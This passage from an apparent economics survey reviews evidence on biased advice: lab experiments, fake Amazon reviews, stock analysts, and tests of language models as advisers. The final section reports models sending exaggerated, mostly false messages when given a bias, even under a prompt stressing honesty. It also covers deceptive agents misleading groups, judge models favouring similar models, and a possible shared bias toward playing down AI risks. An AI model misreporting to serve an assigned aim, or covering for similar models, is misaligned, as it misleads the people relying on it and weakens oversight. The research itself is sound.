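Fréchette and colleagues varied the credibility, χ, of the rule a sender announces. Their 384 participants were undergraduates at New York University. In each round, the computer drew a ball at random from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever he guessed red. Before the draw was revealed to her, the sender announced how often she would report "red" for each colour of ball. She then saw the ball and could secretly change her report, but the change took effect only with probability 1 − χ. Participants played 25 rounds, with a new partner each round.

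With a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2, the receiver can rely on the reports only if at most half are open to interference. Fréchette and colleagues set χ at 20%, 80% and 100%, so interference was possible in 80%, 20% or none of the reports. They measured how informative the senders' reports were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses a perfect Bayesian would make. This correlation is 0 if the reports are useless and 1 if they fully reveal the colour.

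| Credibility (χ) | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The observed figures rise and then level off as predicted, but the measure itself assumes a receiver who switches to red at exactly 50%, which weakens the figures as evidence of a threshold. Fréchette and colleagues also calculated the gap between a Bayesian's average belief in red when the ball was red and when it was blue. The theory predicts gaps of 0, 0.25 and 0.25. The observed gaps rose more gradually, from 0.11 to 0.24 to 0.30.

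Senders understood that commitment restrained them. At 80% credibility, the rules they announced had a correlation of 0.43 with the ball's colour, compared with only 0.02 for the reports they chose after seeing the ball. Receivers understood this too. When red was the better guess judging by the announced rule alone, they guessed red much more often at full credibility than at 20%.

Even so, senders with full credibility conveyed less than the theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this partly to commitment blindness, meaning that some senders chose their rule as if they could not commit to it. Such a sender announces that she will say "red" whatever the ball's colour, which makes her report worthless. In parallel sessions, senders could withhold the colour but couldn't misstate it. A commitment-blind sender then reveals too much, since without commitment she would disclose every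 red ball. At full credibility, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.50 in both settings, so preventing lies should not have helped receivers, but the observed correlation was 0.77 when senders could not lie and 0.34 when they could.

The receivers' behaviour also helps to explain why trust can appear to decline smoothly in averages. Most receivers switched abruptly from guessing blue to guessing red at their own threshold, which often wasn't 50%. Because these thresholds differed, the average chance of guessing red rose steadily with the strength of the evidence.

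None of these experiments tests a critical share directly. Kamijo and colleagues vary the biased share, but the theory predicts no critical share in their game. For the game Fréchette and colleagues use, the theory predicts a critical share of 50% interference, but they ran no sessions near it. In their *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”*, they raise the receiver's threshold to 75%, but only for senders with full commitment. At that threshold the critical share of interference would be one in six, so a session with 20% interference would have been an informative test.

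The drug example could be used for a more direct experiment. The experimenter could program the senders, tell receivers that 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of them always report "favourable", and make a wrong prescription cost three times what a right one earns. A Bayesian receiver who cared only about average earnings would prescribe the drug after every favourable report if 30% of senders always reported "favourable", and after none if 40% did.

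### Reputation in the laboratory

Another experiment, with 417 students in Paris, tested the idea from Sobel's model that an enemy builds trust and then exploits it when a large decision arrives. Each sender advised one receiver for up to 20 rounds, with a new state each round, and the fifth round counted five times as much as each of the others. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were machines that always sent true reports. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's action was from the state. After each round, the receiver learned whether the report had been true.

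In equilibrium, 14% of the human senders should tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth, but 28% did so. They earned an average of 361 points in the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied sooner. After four true reports, a receiver was more likely to be facing a person about to lie than a machine. But 57% of the receivers in that position had grown steadily more trusting and stayed so in the fifth round, while only 24% turned cautious.

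A simple mistake would explain this. The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time on average. If a receiver assumed that they lied at random in every round, then after four true reports he would put the chance that the sender was a machine at 80% and the chance of a lie in the next round at only 10%. He would be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model, because the human sender was saving her lie for the round that mattered.

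This experiment also varied the share of honest senders. When the experimenters cut it from 20% to 10%, the theory predicted that the share of people using the tactic would fall to about 7.5%, but 25% still used it. Behaviour was almost the same whether 80% or 90% of senders were biased, much as it was at 20% and 50% in the experiment by Kamijo and colleagues. Since receivers could choose any action between 0 and 1, the theory again predicts no share of biased senders at which receivers suddenly stop listening.

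The tactic became less effective with experience when receivers knew what the senders wanted. In sessions where everyone knew both players' payoffs, it earned senders considerably more than the alternatives in the first two games but had no significant advantage from the third game on.

There is less evidence on Morris's prediction that unbiased senders will hide what they know to avoid looking biased. Chung and Harbaugh (2017) report the closest test in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. An expert recommended one of two actions, and the decision maker could take either action or an outside option. When decision makers were unsure whether the expert was biased towards one action, biased experts lied more, and unbiased experts tended to recommend the other action even when it was the worse choice.

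Morris describes the same behaviour, but for a different reason. Morris's sender lies now so that the receiver will believe her later. Chung and Harbaugh's experts wanted to persuade the decision maker in the current round, and a recommendation was more persuasive if it didn't look biased. Their unbiased experts also differed from Morris's, because they gained equally from either action and only wanted to keep the decision maker from choosing the outside option. Even when decision makers knew that an expert was unbiased, the expert pandered by recommending whichever action the decision maker already favoured. The experiment shows that people will distort advice to look impartial, but it doesn't show that someone who cares only about the receiver would do so.

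Kamijo and colleagues provide a further hint, because their unbiased advisers did want the guesser to be right. These advisers changed their recommendations 3.7 times on average in the first ten rounds, compared with 2.6 times for the unbiased computer. They were probably giving too little weight to earlier draws rather than trying to look impartial, since 89.5% of their recommendations matched the majority of the three balls they had just drawn. Biased human advisers changed their recommendations nearly as often as unbiased ones.

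### Several senders, and one source heard many times

In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested the idea behind Battaglini's construction, with two biased senders and a two-dimensional state. Full revelation was an equilibrium of their game. Receivers learned the whole state in some settings, but usually only part of it. Senders exaggerated in the direction of their bias, as lone senders do, and receivers didn't fully correct for it.

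Other experiments with the same structure show that receivers identify the state more often with two senders than with one. The improvement is smaller when the truthful equilibrium depends on implausible beliefs about what an unexpected pair of reports means. This supports Ambrus and Takahashi's objection to such equilibria, since people apparently have trouble coordinating on punishments that make little sense to carry out. The model also fits the results better if it includes some honest senders.

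People can misjudge how many independent sources they have, even when they don't have to worry about the sources' motives. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals and paid them for accuracy. One group saw four independent signals, while the other saw the first signal directly and then three reports that each averaged it with a new one. Participants knew how the reports were made, so they could recover the same four signals with simple arithmetic.

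For example, suppose the first signal is 400 and the other three are 0. The average of the four signals is 100. The second group would see 400, 200, 200 and 200, and a participant who averaged these numbers would get 250, because this counts the first signal again in every report. Many participants made this mistake, while others came close to the right answer. Most of them could do the arithmetic. When Enke and Zimmermann drew their attention to the underlying signals, their estimates improved a great deal.

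This supports the assumption about receivers in Levy and colleagues' model of correlation neglect, at least for some people. However, the computers in the experiment had no aims, so the experiment doesn't show whether a biased sender would discover and exploit the mistake, or whether receivers would remain as careless if they suspected that someone had arranged the repetition.

### What students, small stakes and stated probabilities can show

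Most of these participants were university students. Studies in many countries find an aversion to lying, and students in both America and Taiwan overcommunicate, so neither seems limited to one campus. Professional advisers may still behave differently, because they choose their work, learn what their clients will believe and may come to see some exaggeration as normal. *Biased advice*, a study of lay people who received advice, finds that access to an unbiased adviser had the strongest influence on how well they did, but that they were poor judges of when they needed one. Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest often hurt them when the advice was sound, because advisers with conflicts can give good or bad advice and the disclosure doesn't show which it is.

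The stakes were also small. In the experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, a correct guess added ten percentage points to the chance of winning 500 yen, so it was worth 30 to 45 US cents. Stakes of this size can show whether people notice an incentive, but not how they would act if a career or a patient's health depended on it. Higher stakes might make receivers reason more carefully. Gneezy's results suggest that they would also make senders lie more, even if the harm to the receiver grew as much as the sender's gain. The honesty rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to the share of drug companies or stock analysts who are biased.

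The experimenters usually told participants the probabilities. A receiver may know, for example, that exactly half of senders are biased and how accurate the honest ones are. Researchers can then test separately whether receivers use these numbers correctly, and receivers' insensitivity to the biased share is more striking because they know what that share is. Outside the laboratory, however, most receivers have to estimate the share from reports that may themselves come from biased senders, and these experiments leave that problem out. Stating the probabilities may also make participants more suspicious, because the instructions remind them that the sender might lie, a possibility that many receivers outside the laboratory never consider.

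## Evidence from reviews and financial advice

An experimenter can set the biased share, β, but a researcher studying a real market has to infer it while biased senders try to hide their bias. Counting favourable reports has the same identification problem that arose with many senders, so researchers look for evidence outside the reports. Some watch the places where sellers buy fake reviews, some train software on known cases, and some compare senders with and without a visible conflict of interest.

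### Watching sellers buy reviews

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) studies products sold on Amazon, where many sellers recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. A group member buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes adding $5 to $10. Research assistants monitored these groups and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers bought reviews between October 2019 and June 2020.

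This shows which products sellers bought reviews for, but not which of those products' reviews were fake. Because a fairly small pool of people writes the fakes, Gandhi and colleagues treat a reviewer as fake if he gave five stars to more than one of these products. By this measure, fakes make up 47% of five-star reviews for the average product in this group. The same reviewers wrote only 0.6% of the reviews of honest sellers' products. The measure can err in both directions, since an ordinary customer may have liked two of the products, and a paid reviewer may appear in the data only once.

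Fake reviews raise the ratings of products that buy them by an average of 0.7 stars. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that 41% of genuine reviewers are happy with the average product that buys reviews, compared with 64% for the average product that doesn't. By their formula, the first product would look as good as the second if 39% of its reviews were fake.

In an earlier study of the same Facebook groups, Sherry He and colleagues found that sales rose as soon as a seller began buying fake reviews. *Study examines the impact of fake online reviews on sales* (2022) reports that Amazon deleted about half of the reviews of these products, but took more than 100 days on average. Lie detection helped the receiver in the drug example because it came before he acted, but Amazon's deletions come too late for most of the shoppers the seller wants to persuade.

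### What shoppers believe

Gandhi and colleagues also needed to know how common shoppers expect fake reviews to be. In July 2023 they surveyed 401 people, who estimated on average that sellers had bought fake reviews for 31% of Amazon products. In the researchers' own data the figure was 19%, but that data isn't a random sample of Amazon because they built it around products whose sellers were known to buy reviews.

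Each person then looked at ten product pages and estimated the probability that each product had bought reviews. The average estimate was 42% for products that had them and 39% for products that didn't. In a second survey, people could also read the reviews, and those who did gave average estimates of 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively. Like the receiver in the models, these shoppers had some idea of the biased share but couldn't tell which senders were biased.

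Shoppers also looked for the wrong signs. Their suspicion rose with a product's rating but hardly changed with its number of reviews. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023) presents an early version of the data, in which 62% of the highest-rated products with very few reviews had bought fake reviews, compared with 21% of those with roughly 300 to 1,000 reviews. Shoppers guessed 49% and 47%.

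The survey's payment rule makes these numbers less reliable. A person who answered x% earned x cents if the product's seller had bought fake reviews and 100 − x cents if not. Someone who thought the probability was 40% would expect to earn 52 cents by saying so but 60 cents by answering 0%, so the answers may not match what people believed. They may also be quite noisy, since people who saw an Amazon gift card gave an average probability of 11% that its seller had bought fake reviews.

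### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews can harm shoppers by leading them to buy bad products (misinformation) or by making them doubt honest ratings (mistrust). To separate the two, Gandhi and colleagues estimated how demand responds to price and expected quality, then simulated the market with fake reviews, with suspicious shoppers, with both and with neither. The table shows the change in shoppers' welfare compared with the market with neither.

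| What is present | Sellers keep their prices | Sellers adjust their prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews that shoppers believe | −0.73% | −0.79% |
| Suspicion without any fake reviews | −0.04% | +0.15% |
| Fake reviews and suspicion | −0.78% | −0.68% |

Misinformation causes nearly all the harm. Mistrust also leads to many mistakes, but they are small because a suspicious shopper usually ends up with something almost as good.

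Price competition offsets the rest of the harm. Suppose two pairs of headphones cost nothing to make. Ratings put their quality at 0.9 and 0.5, and shoppers would pay $50 for each full point of quality. If shoppers believe the ratings, competition drives the worse pair's price to zero, and the better pair can sell for $20. If they distrust the high rating and estimate the better pair's quality at 0.7, its seller can charge only $10. Shoppers who buy it still get a quality of 0.9 but pay $10 less. The cheap-talk models in earlier sections omit this effect because nobody in them sets a price based on the receiver's beliefs.

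In the 2025 version of the paper, Gandhi and colleagues conclude more cautiously that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust, rather than turning it into a gain. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that, in this version, fake reviews raise unit sales by 27.2% for products whose sellers buy them and lower sales of honest sellers' products by 4.4%.

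These estimates rest on the model's assumptions that shoppers know how quality is distributed and apply Bayes' rule to the beliefs measured in the survey, so they can't be used to test those assumptions. The 2024 draft also puts the average loss per shopper at $0.24 in one place and $0.15 in another, both 1% or less of a typical price.

The draft is also inconsistent about Amazon's interests. In the text, Amazon earns slightly more with fake reviews, but in the table of simulations it loses about 1% of its revenue. The 2025 version also concludes that fakes ultimately harm the platform. In the table, Amazon gains from removing fakes only if shoppers notice and start to trust ratings again. If it removes them quietly and shoppers stay suspicious, its revenue falls by a further 0.8%. A platform may therefore put more effort into looking strict than into catching fakes.

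### The British government's estimates

*Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a study by Alma Economics for the British government, used the data from the Facebook groups to train a program to detect fake reviews, then applied it to about two million reviews. The program classed 11% to 13% of Amazon reviews as fake, depending on the type of product, and 32% to 46% of those on eight smaller websites. Weighting each website by its number of reviews gives 15% overall, so the study's headline range is 11% to 15%.

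The program's reported accuracy on reviews held back for testing was above 99.9%, which is hard to believe when two other methods reached only about 83% on the same data. The earlier method the study builds on was right about 86% of the time. Many of the clues the program used describe a product rather than a single review, such as how many reviewers the product shares with others. If some reviews of a product were in the training data and others were in the test data, the program could have done well simply by recognising the product.

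Errors of that size would greatly distort the estimated share of fake reviews. A program that wrongly flags 14% of genuine reviews would flag 14% of the reviews on a website with no fakes at all. If a program wrongly flags 5% of genuine reviews, catches 80% of fakes, and flags 12% of all reviews, about 9% are fake. The Facebook data also identify products whose sellers bought reviews, but Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about half of those products' five-star reviews are genuine. The range of 11% to 15% is therefore a rough guess, and it mostly describes old reviews because the Amazon reviews date from 2018 or earlier.

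Alma Economics also ran an experiment in which 4,818 people in Britain each chose one of three similar products on a mock shopping website. All three had the same price and a rating of 4.5 stars. For some participants, five of the 25 reviews of one product were fake. Well-written fakes raised the chance that people chose that product by 3.1 percentage points, and by 9.2 points if it cost more than £80. Crude fakes, including one that asked how to claim a £20 voucher, lowered it by 5.3 points, so a seller can do worse by posting fakes that readers detect than by posting none.

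Some participants also saw a banner saying that the website had taken steps to moderate misleading content. The study concludes that the banner didn't counter the fake reviews. However, it describes its results as comparisons with people who saw only genuine reviews and no banner. If so, neither kind of fake review had a significant effect when the banner was present. The experiment therefore leaves it unclear whether such a banner helps.

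The study estimates that fake reviews cost British shoppers £50 million to £312 million a year, but this range depends heavily on assumptions. One is that people misled by a fake review lose between half and nine tenths of what they spend. Another is that fake reviews are spread evenly across products, although reviews that were equally common everywhere would give no product an advantage.

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, found a much larger effect when 10,000 British participants had a financial incentive to choose well. They chose among five products, one of them inferior, and fake reviews cost them about 12 cents per dollar spent. An educational warning reduced the loss by 44%, which supports Knapp's case for alerting naive receivers. The loss is probably much smaller on Amazon because products whose sellers buy reviews account for only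 about 16% of sales there, according to Gandhi and colleagues' simulation.

Many shoppers now read an AI summary instead of the reviews. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that these summaries give fake reviews too much weight because of how the software picks out key words and how people write fake reviews. The sales ranks of products with low grades for review credibility improved by 20% on average.

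### Analysts with a visible conflict of interest

Stock analysts make a useful comparison because researchers can observe some of their conflicts of interest. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter manages the sale. The bank's analysts may then recommend the shares, and they have a reason to favor its client. Analysts at other banks follow the same companies without that tie.

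Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, compared buy recommendations from underwriters' analysts with those from unaffiliated analysts. Share prices rose less when the recommendation came from an underwriter's analyst, so investors discounted the conflicted advice. But the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended also did worse afterwards, which means investors hadn't discounted it enough.

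Investors differ in a way that this average does not show. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to distinguish large investors from small ones.

| Analyst's recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong buy" | buy | buy |
| "Buy" | don't react | buy |
| "Hold" | sell | don't react |

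Large investors read each recommendation as if it were one step lower, and they discounted more when the analyst worked for the underwriter. Small investors took recommendations literally. The two groups resemble the alert and naive receivers in the models, but trade size is only a rough guide to who is trading, and large investors may also have had better information of their own.

Part of this discounting follows from Morgan and Stocken's result that analysts with aligned incentives can sometimes convey bad news credibly, but never good news. Suppose a stock is equally likely to be worth $10, $20 or $30. Honest analysts, who make up 70% of the total, say "sell", "hold" or "buy" accordingly, while the other 30% want a high price and always say "buy". Investors can believe "sell" or "hold" and value the stock at $10 or $20. After "buy", they value it at only $24.38, because some "buy" recommendations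 are for stocks worth $10 or $20.

Morgan and Stocken also show that coarse categories like those brokers use can arise in equilibrium, and that making analysts' incentives more transparent may reduce the information in their reports.

The simple example treats "hold" as perfectly credible, so it doesn't explain why large investors sell after a "hold" recommendation. Models of lying costs fit that behaviour better, because when exaggeration is predictable, "hold" can mean "sell".

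American regulators changed the rules in 2002 and 2003 to separate analysts from their banks' other business. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that favourable recommendations then became rarer and more informative, as Bayes' rule predicts when the share of biased senders falls. But neutral and unfavourable recommendations became more common and less informative, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. The basic model doesn't predict this loss of information, because its biased senders never give bad news, so removing them leaves the credibility of bad news unchanged.

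### Bias, honest error and the choice to report

An honest sender can still give a flattering report. A company may choose as its underwriter the bank whose analysts think most highly of it. Those analysts would then be too optimistic on average even if they reported exactly what they believed, and their recommendations would do badly, as Michaely and Womack found they did.

In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) tried to distinguish sincere over-optimism from strategic distortion. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a stock should both recommend it too warmly and forecast earnings that are too high. A strategic analyst has a reason to keep the forecast low, because companies like to beat forecasts. They found that many analysts, especially those whose incentives conflicted with investors' interests, combined generous recommendations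 with modest forecasts, a pattern that sincere optimism alone can't easily explain.

Who chooses to report also matters. Suppose 60% of buyers are satisfied with a product, and satisfied buyers are twice as likely to write a review as the others. Then 75% of its reviews will be favourable, although all of them are honest. The percentage would be the same if all buyers were equally likely to write a review and 37.5% of the product's reviews were favourable fakes. Gandhi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by observing purchases of fake reviews, but they still measure quality by the opinions of genuine customers who chose to write. An analyst who dislikes a company may stop covering it instead of recommending that investors sell, so the remaining recommendations are too favourable even if each one is sincere.

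These studies provide little evidence on whether trust collapses when the share of biased senders reaches a critical level. Sales and stock prices combine many people's decisions, so they can hide abrupt changes by individuals, as averages did in the laboratory. A direct test would need data on individual receivers and a known change in the share of biased senders, and the market studies have neither.

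## Tests on language models as advisers

A researcher can give a language model the same private information thousands of times and change only its stated incentives, which nobody can do with a stock analyst. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game.

### Models as biased senders

Each prompt gave the model the state, its upward bias b and its payoff rule, and the model wrote one short message. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. One version of the prompt only stated the payoffs, another instructed the model to maximise its payoff, and a third stated that accuracy and honesty were important.

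The researchers registered a plan to test four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). They later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), which work through a problem before answering. They collected 39,569 messages in all.

The receiver was a program that compared messages with true states and estimated the average state behind each message. It resembles an alert receiver with a long record of the sender's past reports. The main score, normalised mutual information, measures how well the messages identify which of 20 equal bands contains the state, from 0 if they carry no information about it to 1 if they always identify the band.

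| Bias (b) | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Score in that equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less information as the bias grew, but always far more than the equilibrium predicts. People do the same in laboratory experiments. The averages exclude Llama, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

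Most of these messages were false, despite the paper's title. On average, the models stated the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of messages were within 0.002 of that sum. A third of the messages came from the prompt that stressed honesty, so the models must have exaggerated under that prompt too. They behaved like a sender who expects the receiver to believe her and reasons no further.

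A receiver can correct for a constant exaggeration by subtracting it. Judging from the typical sender's loss, the receiver's loss was about 0.002 when the bias was 0.12, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium. Even a receiver who didn't know whether the sender was biased would do fairly well. Suppose half of senders have no bias, half have a bias of 0.12, and all report the state plus their bias. If the report is 0.62, the state is either 0.62 or 0.50, so the receiver chooses 0.56, is off by 0.06 either way, and has a loss of 0.0036.

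When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models almost never did.

Some models may have been using a memorized textbook formula. When the researchers specified more intervals than any equilibrium could have, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly named a true equilibrium interval, in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5, which had done well when given the right number, did so in at most 2%.

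The first analysis missed this ability because its program took only the first number in each message. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. It therefore recorded GPT-5.5 as using two intervals when the model had stated the exact boundaries of all seven. The researchers found the mistake by checking the text of the messages.

The models had no incentive to be vague in this experiment, because the receiver learns what each message means on average, so reporting intervals only adds to the sender's loss. Telling models the number of intervals increased their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would hide information when doing so would reduce its loss. It also has no sender like the one in the drug example, who wants the prescription in both states.

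### What an assigned bias can show

A bias stated in a prompt is an instruction. The prompt specifies the bias's exact size, which stays the same from one message to the next. The experiment therefore shows how models behave when given an explicit aim that differs from the receiver's, as a shopping assistant would be if its operator told it to promote certain products.

Unlike an assigned bias, one acquired in training may vary between topics, and the model may be unable to describe it, so a receiver couldn't subtract it. For instance, a model that learned from its raters to give reassuring answers might show no sign of this in a test that assigns it a bias of 0.12.

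Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which senders were trained inside the game by reinforcement learning. These senders also revealed less as their bias grew. A closer test for language models would be to reward a model according to the payoffs without telling it the bias, then examine how it reports to new receivers.

### How often models make the same mistake

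A receiver who consults several models needs to know how independent they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

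A shared developer accounted for surprisingly little of this. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the matching rate by 2 percentage points, while the regression implies a rise of about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second, the same gain in accuracy raised the rate by 5 points, a shared developer by 7, and a shared base architecture by 8.

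Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. If two independent models are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, their expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

The overlap measure, called CAPA, is then

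(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, their overlap is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its chosen answer. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing those of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

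Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A model that checks other models' reports may therefore be least critical of reports containing errors it would make itself.

Both chance levels assume that models that err are equally likely to choose any wrong option. If 70% of them choose one wrong option and 15% choose each of two others, two independent models that both err will match 54% of the time, not far below the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong option is to be chosen. Across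 38 newer models and ten sets of questions, the overlap remained above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing shared the most patterns and 0.09 for those whose writing shared the fewest.

That correction helps explain why models err together, but a receiver counting votes needs the uncorrected rate. If five models give the same wrong answer to a trick question, their agreement misleads him whether it comes from shared training data or from a question that would fool anyone.

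Among newer models, sharing a developer also has only a small effect on the correlation between two models' errors. The table gives this correlation in two 2026 studies, Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

| Task | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions, mostly easy (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder multiple-choice questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
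| Choosing the better of two answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 (leading models) |

In the last study, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A receiver might therefore gain more independence by adding an open-weight model than by adding one from another leading developer, although the open-weight model may be less accurate.

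Forecasts look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the effective-sample-size formula, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. However, some of the models' correlation would arise even if they reasoned independently, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

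Pairwise figures can still understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen asked 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all the models failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, though the observed rate is imprecise because it rests on so few problems. Multiple-choice questions can also make a panel look more independent than it is, because with enough models, one will guess the right option. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when 79 of those questions were asked without options, all the models failed on 13%.

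Majority votes are less accurate when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, although the best single model was right on 91% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98%.

### Models that hear conflicting advice

Language models can also be receivers. The tests that come closest to changing the biased share, β, give a model several other answers and vary how many are wrong. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model saw answers from seven peers, and the table shows how often it adopted the wrong answer.

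| Peers giving the wrong answer | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28% | 10% | 7% |
| 6 | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 15% | 6% | 1% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 0.3% |

Large models improved with each additional correct peer, while small and medium ones barely changed until the numbers of correct and incorrect peers were nearly equal. A sharp change at that point could be reasonable. If the peers are independent and equally reliable, Bayes' rule implies that the answer with more support is more likely to be right, so a model with little information of its own should follow the majority. But only two of the models were small, so their pattern may not be typical.

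Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, asked each of 23 open-weight models a question alone, then showed it scripted answers from peers. On average, the share of correct answers that models gave up rose gradually as peer support for a wrong answer grew. On general-knowledge questions, models gave up 11% after seeing one wrong peer, 15% after a wrong majority with one correct dissenter, and 23% after four wrong peers. On short factual questions, where a model can do little to check its memory, the figures were 43%, 55% and 71%.

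Telling models to be more sceptical also made them ignore good advice. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect, reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned because of wrong peers by 8 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of corrections they accepted from right peers by 15 points. Asking models to reason before answering improved both rates on subjects where they could work out the answer themselves. Reasoning gives the model some information of its own, so it no longer has to trust either everyone or no one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the more often a model is right on its own, the more reliable a source must be to improve its answers.

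Sharp thresholds appear when models talk to each other repeatedly. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studies groups of 32 agents that discuss whether a claim is true for eight rounds. Some groups move towards the truth if the share of agents that start on the correct side is above a tipping point, and towards the falsehood if it is below. The claim's wording shifts this point. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a similar transition, in which small individual leanings and a tendency to conform produce a biased consensus, and finds that mixing different agents makes this less likely. These thresholds come from agents influencing each other, whereas the critical share in the drug example applies to one receiver reading one report.

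In most of these tests the peers are simply mistaken, but two others use advisers that try to mislead. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent in a group holds part of the evidence, and one deceptive member makes the group less likely to recover the facts. Most of the damage happens in the first round of discussion. In *Under the Influence* (2026), malicious advice from a single adviser reduced Claude Opus 4.8's performance by 10% at merging code and by 75% at navigating websites.

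Neither test gives the receiver the share of biased advisers and varies it, so neither can find a critical share. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives a model the accuracy of a single predictor and compares the model's response with Bayes' rule. Researchers could adapt this method to run the drug experiment, suggested earlier for human receivers, on language models.

### Shared errors and shared aims

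None of these studies measures whether different models have the same aims. The error studies show that models get the same questions wrong, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues assigned every model the same aim. The finding that model judges prefer similar models comes closest, but this could be because a judge accepts the mistakes it would have made.

The similarity of two models' errors doesn't show how similar their aims are. Two models could miss different exam questions and still both play down the risks of AI systems, while two copies of one model with different instructions could share almost every error but have different aims. It would therefore be wrong to use an error correlation of 0.42 as ρ, the correlation between senders' types. In the drug example, doing so would put the critical share for a large panel at 79%, but the true ρ could be close to 0 or to 1. Different errors also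 don't show that the models' aims differ in the way needed for competition between misaligned systems to protect a user.

To measure shared aims, researchers would need questions on which a suspected aim predicts the direction of the error. For example, they could ask models from several developers to assess the safety of AI products and of comparable products from other industries, using cases where the right answer is known. If the same models were too favourable across many cases, but only about the AI products, this would be evidence of a common bias. It wouldn't prove a common aim, because the models might all have learned from the same overly favourable sources.
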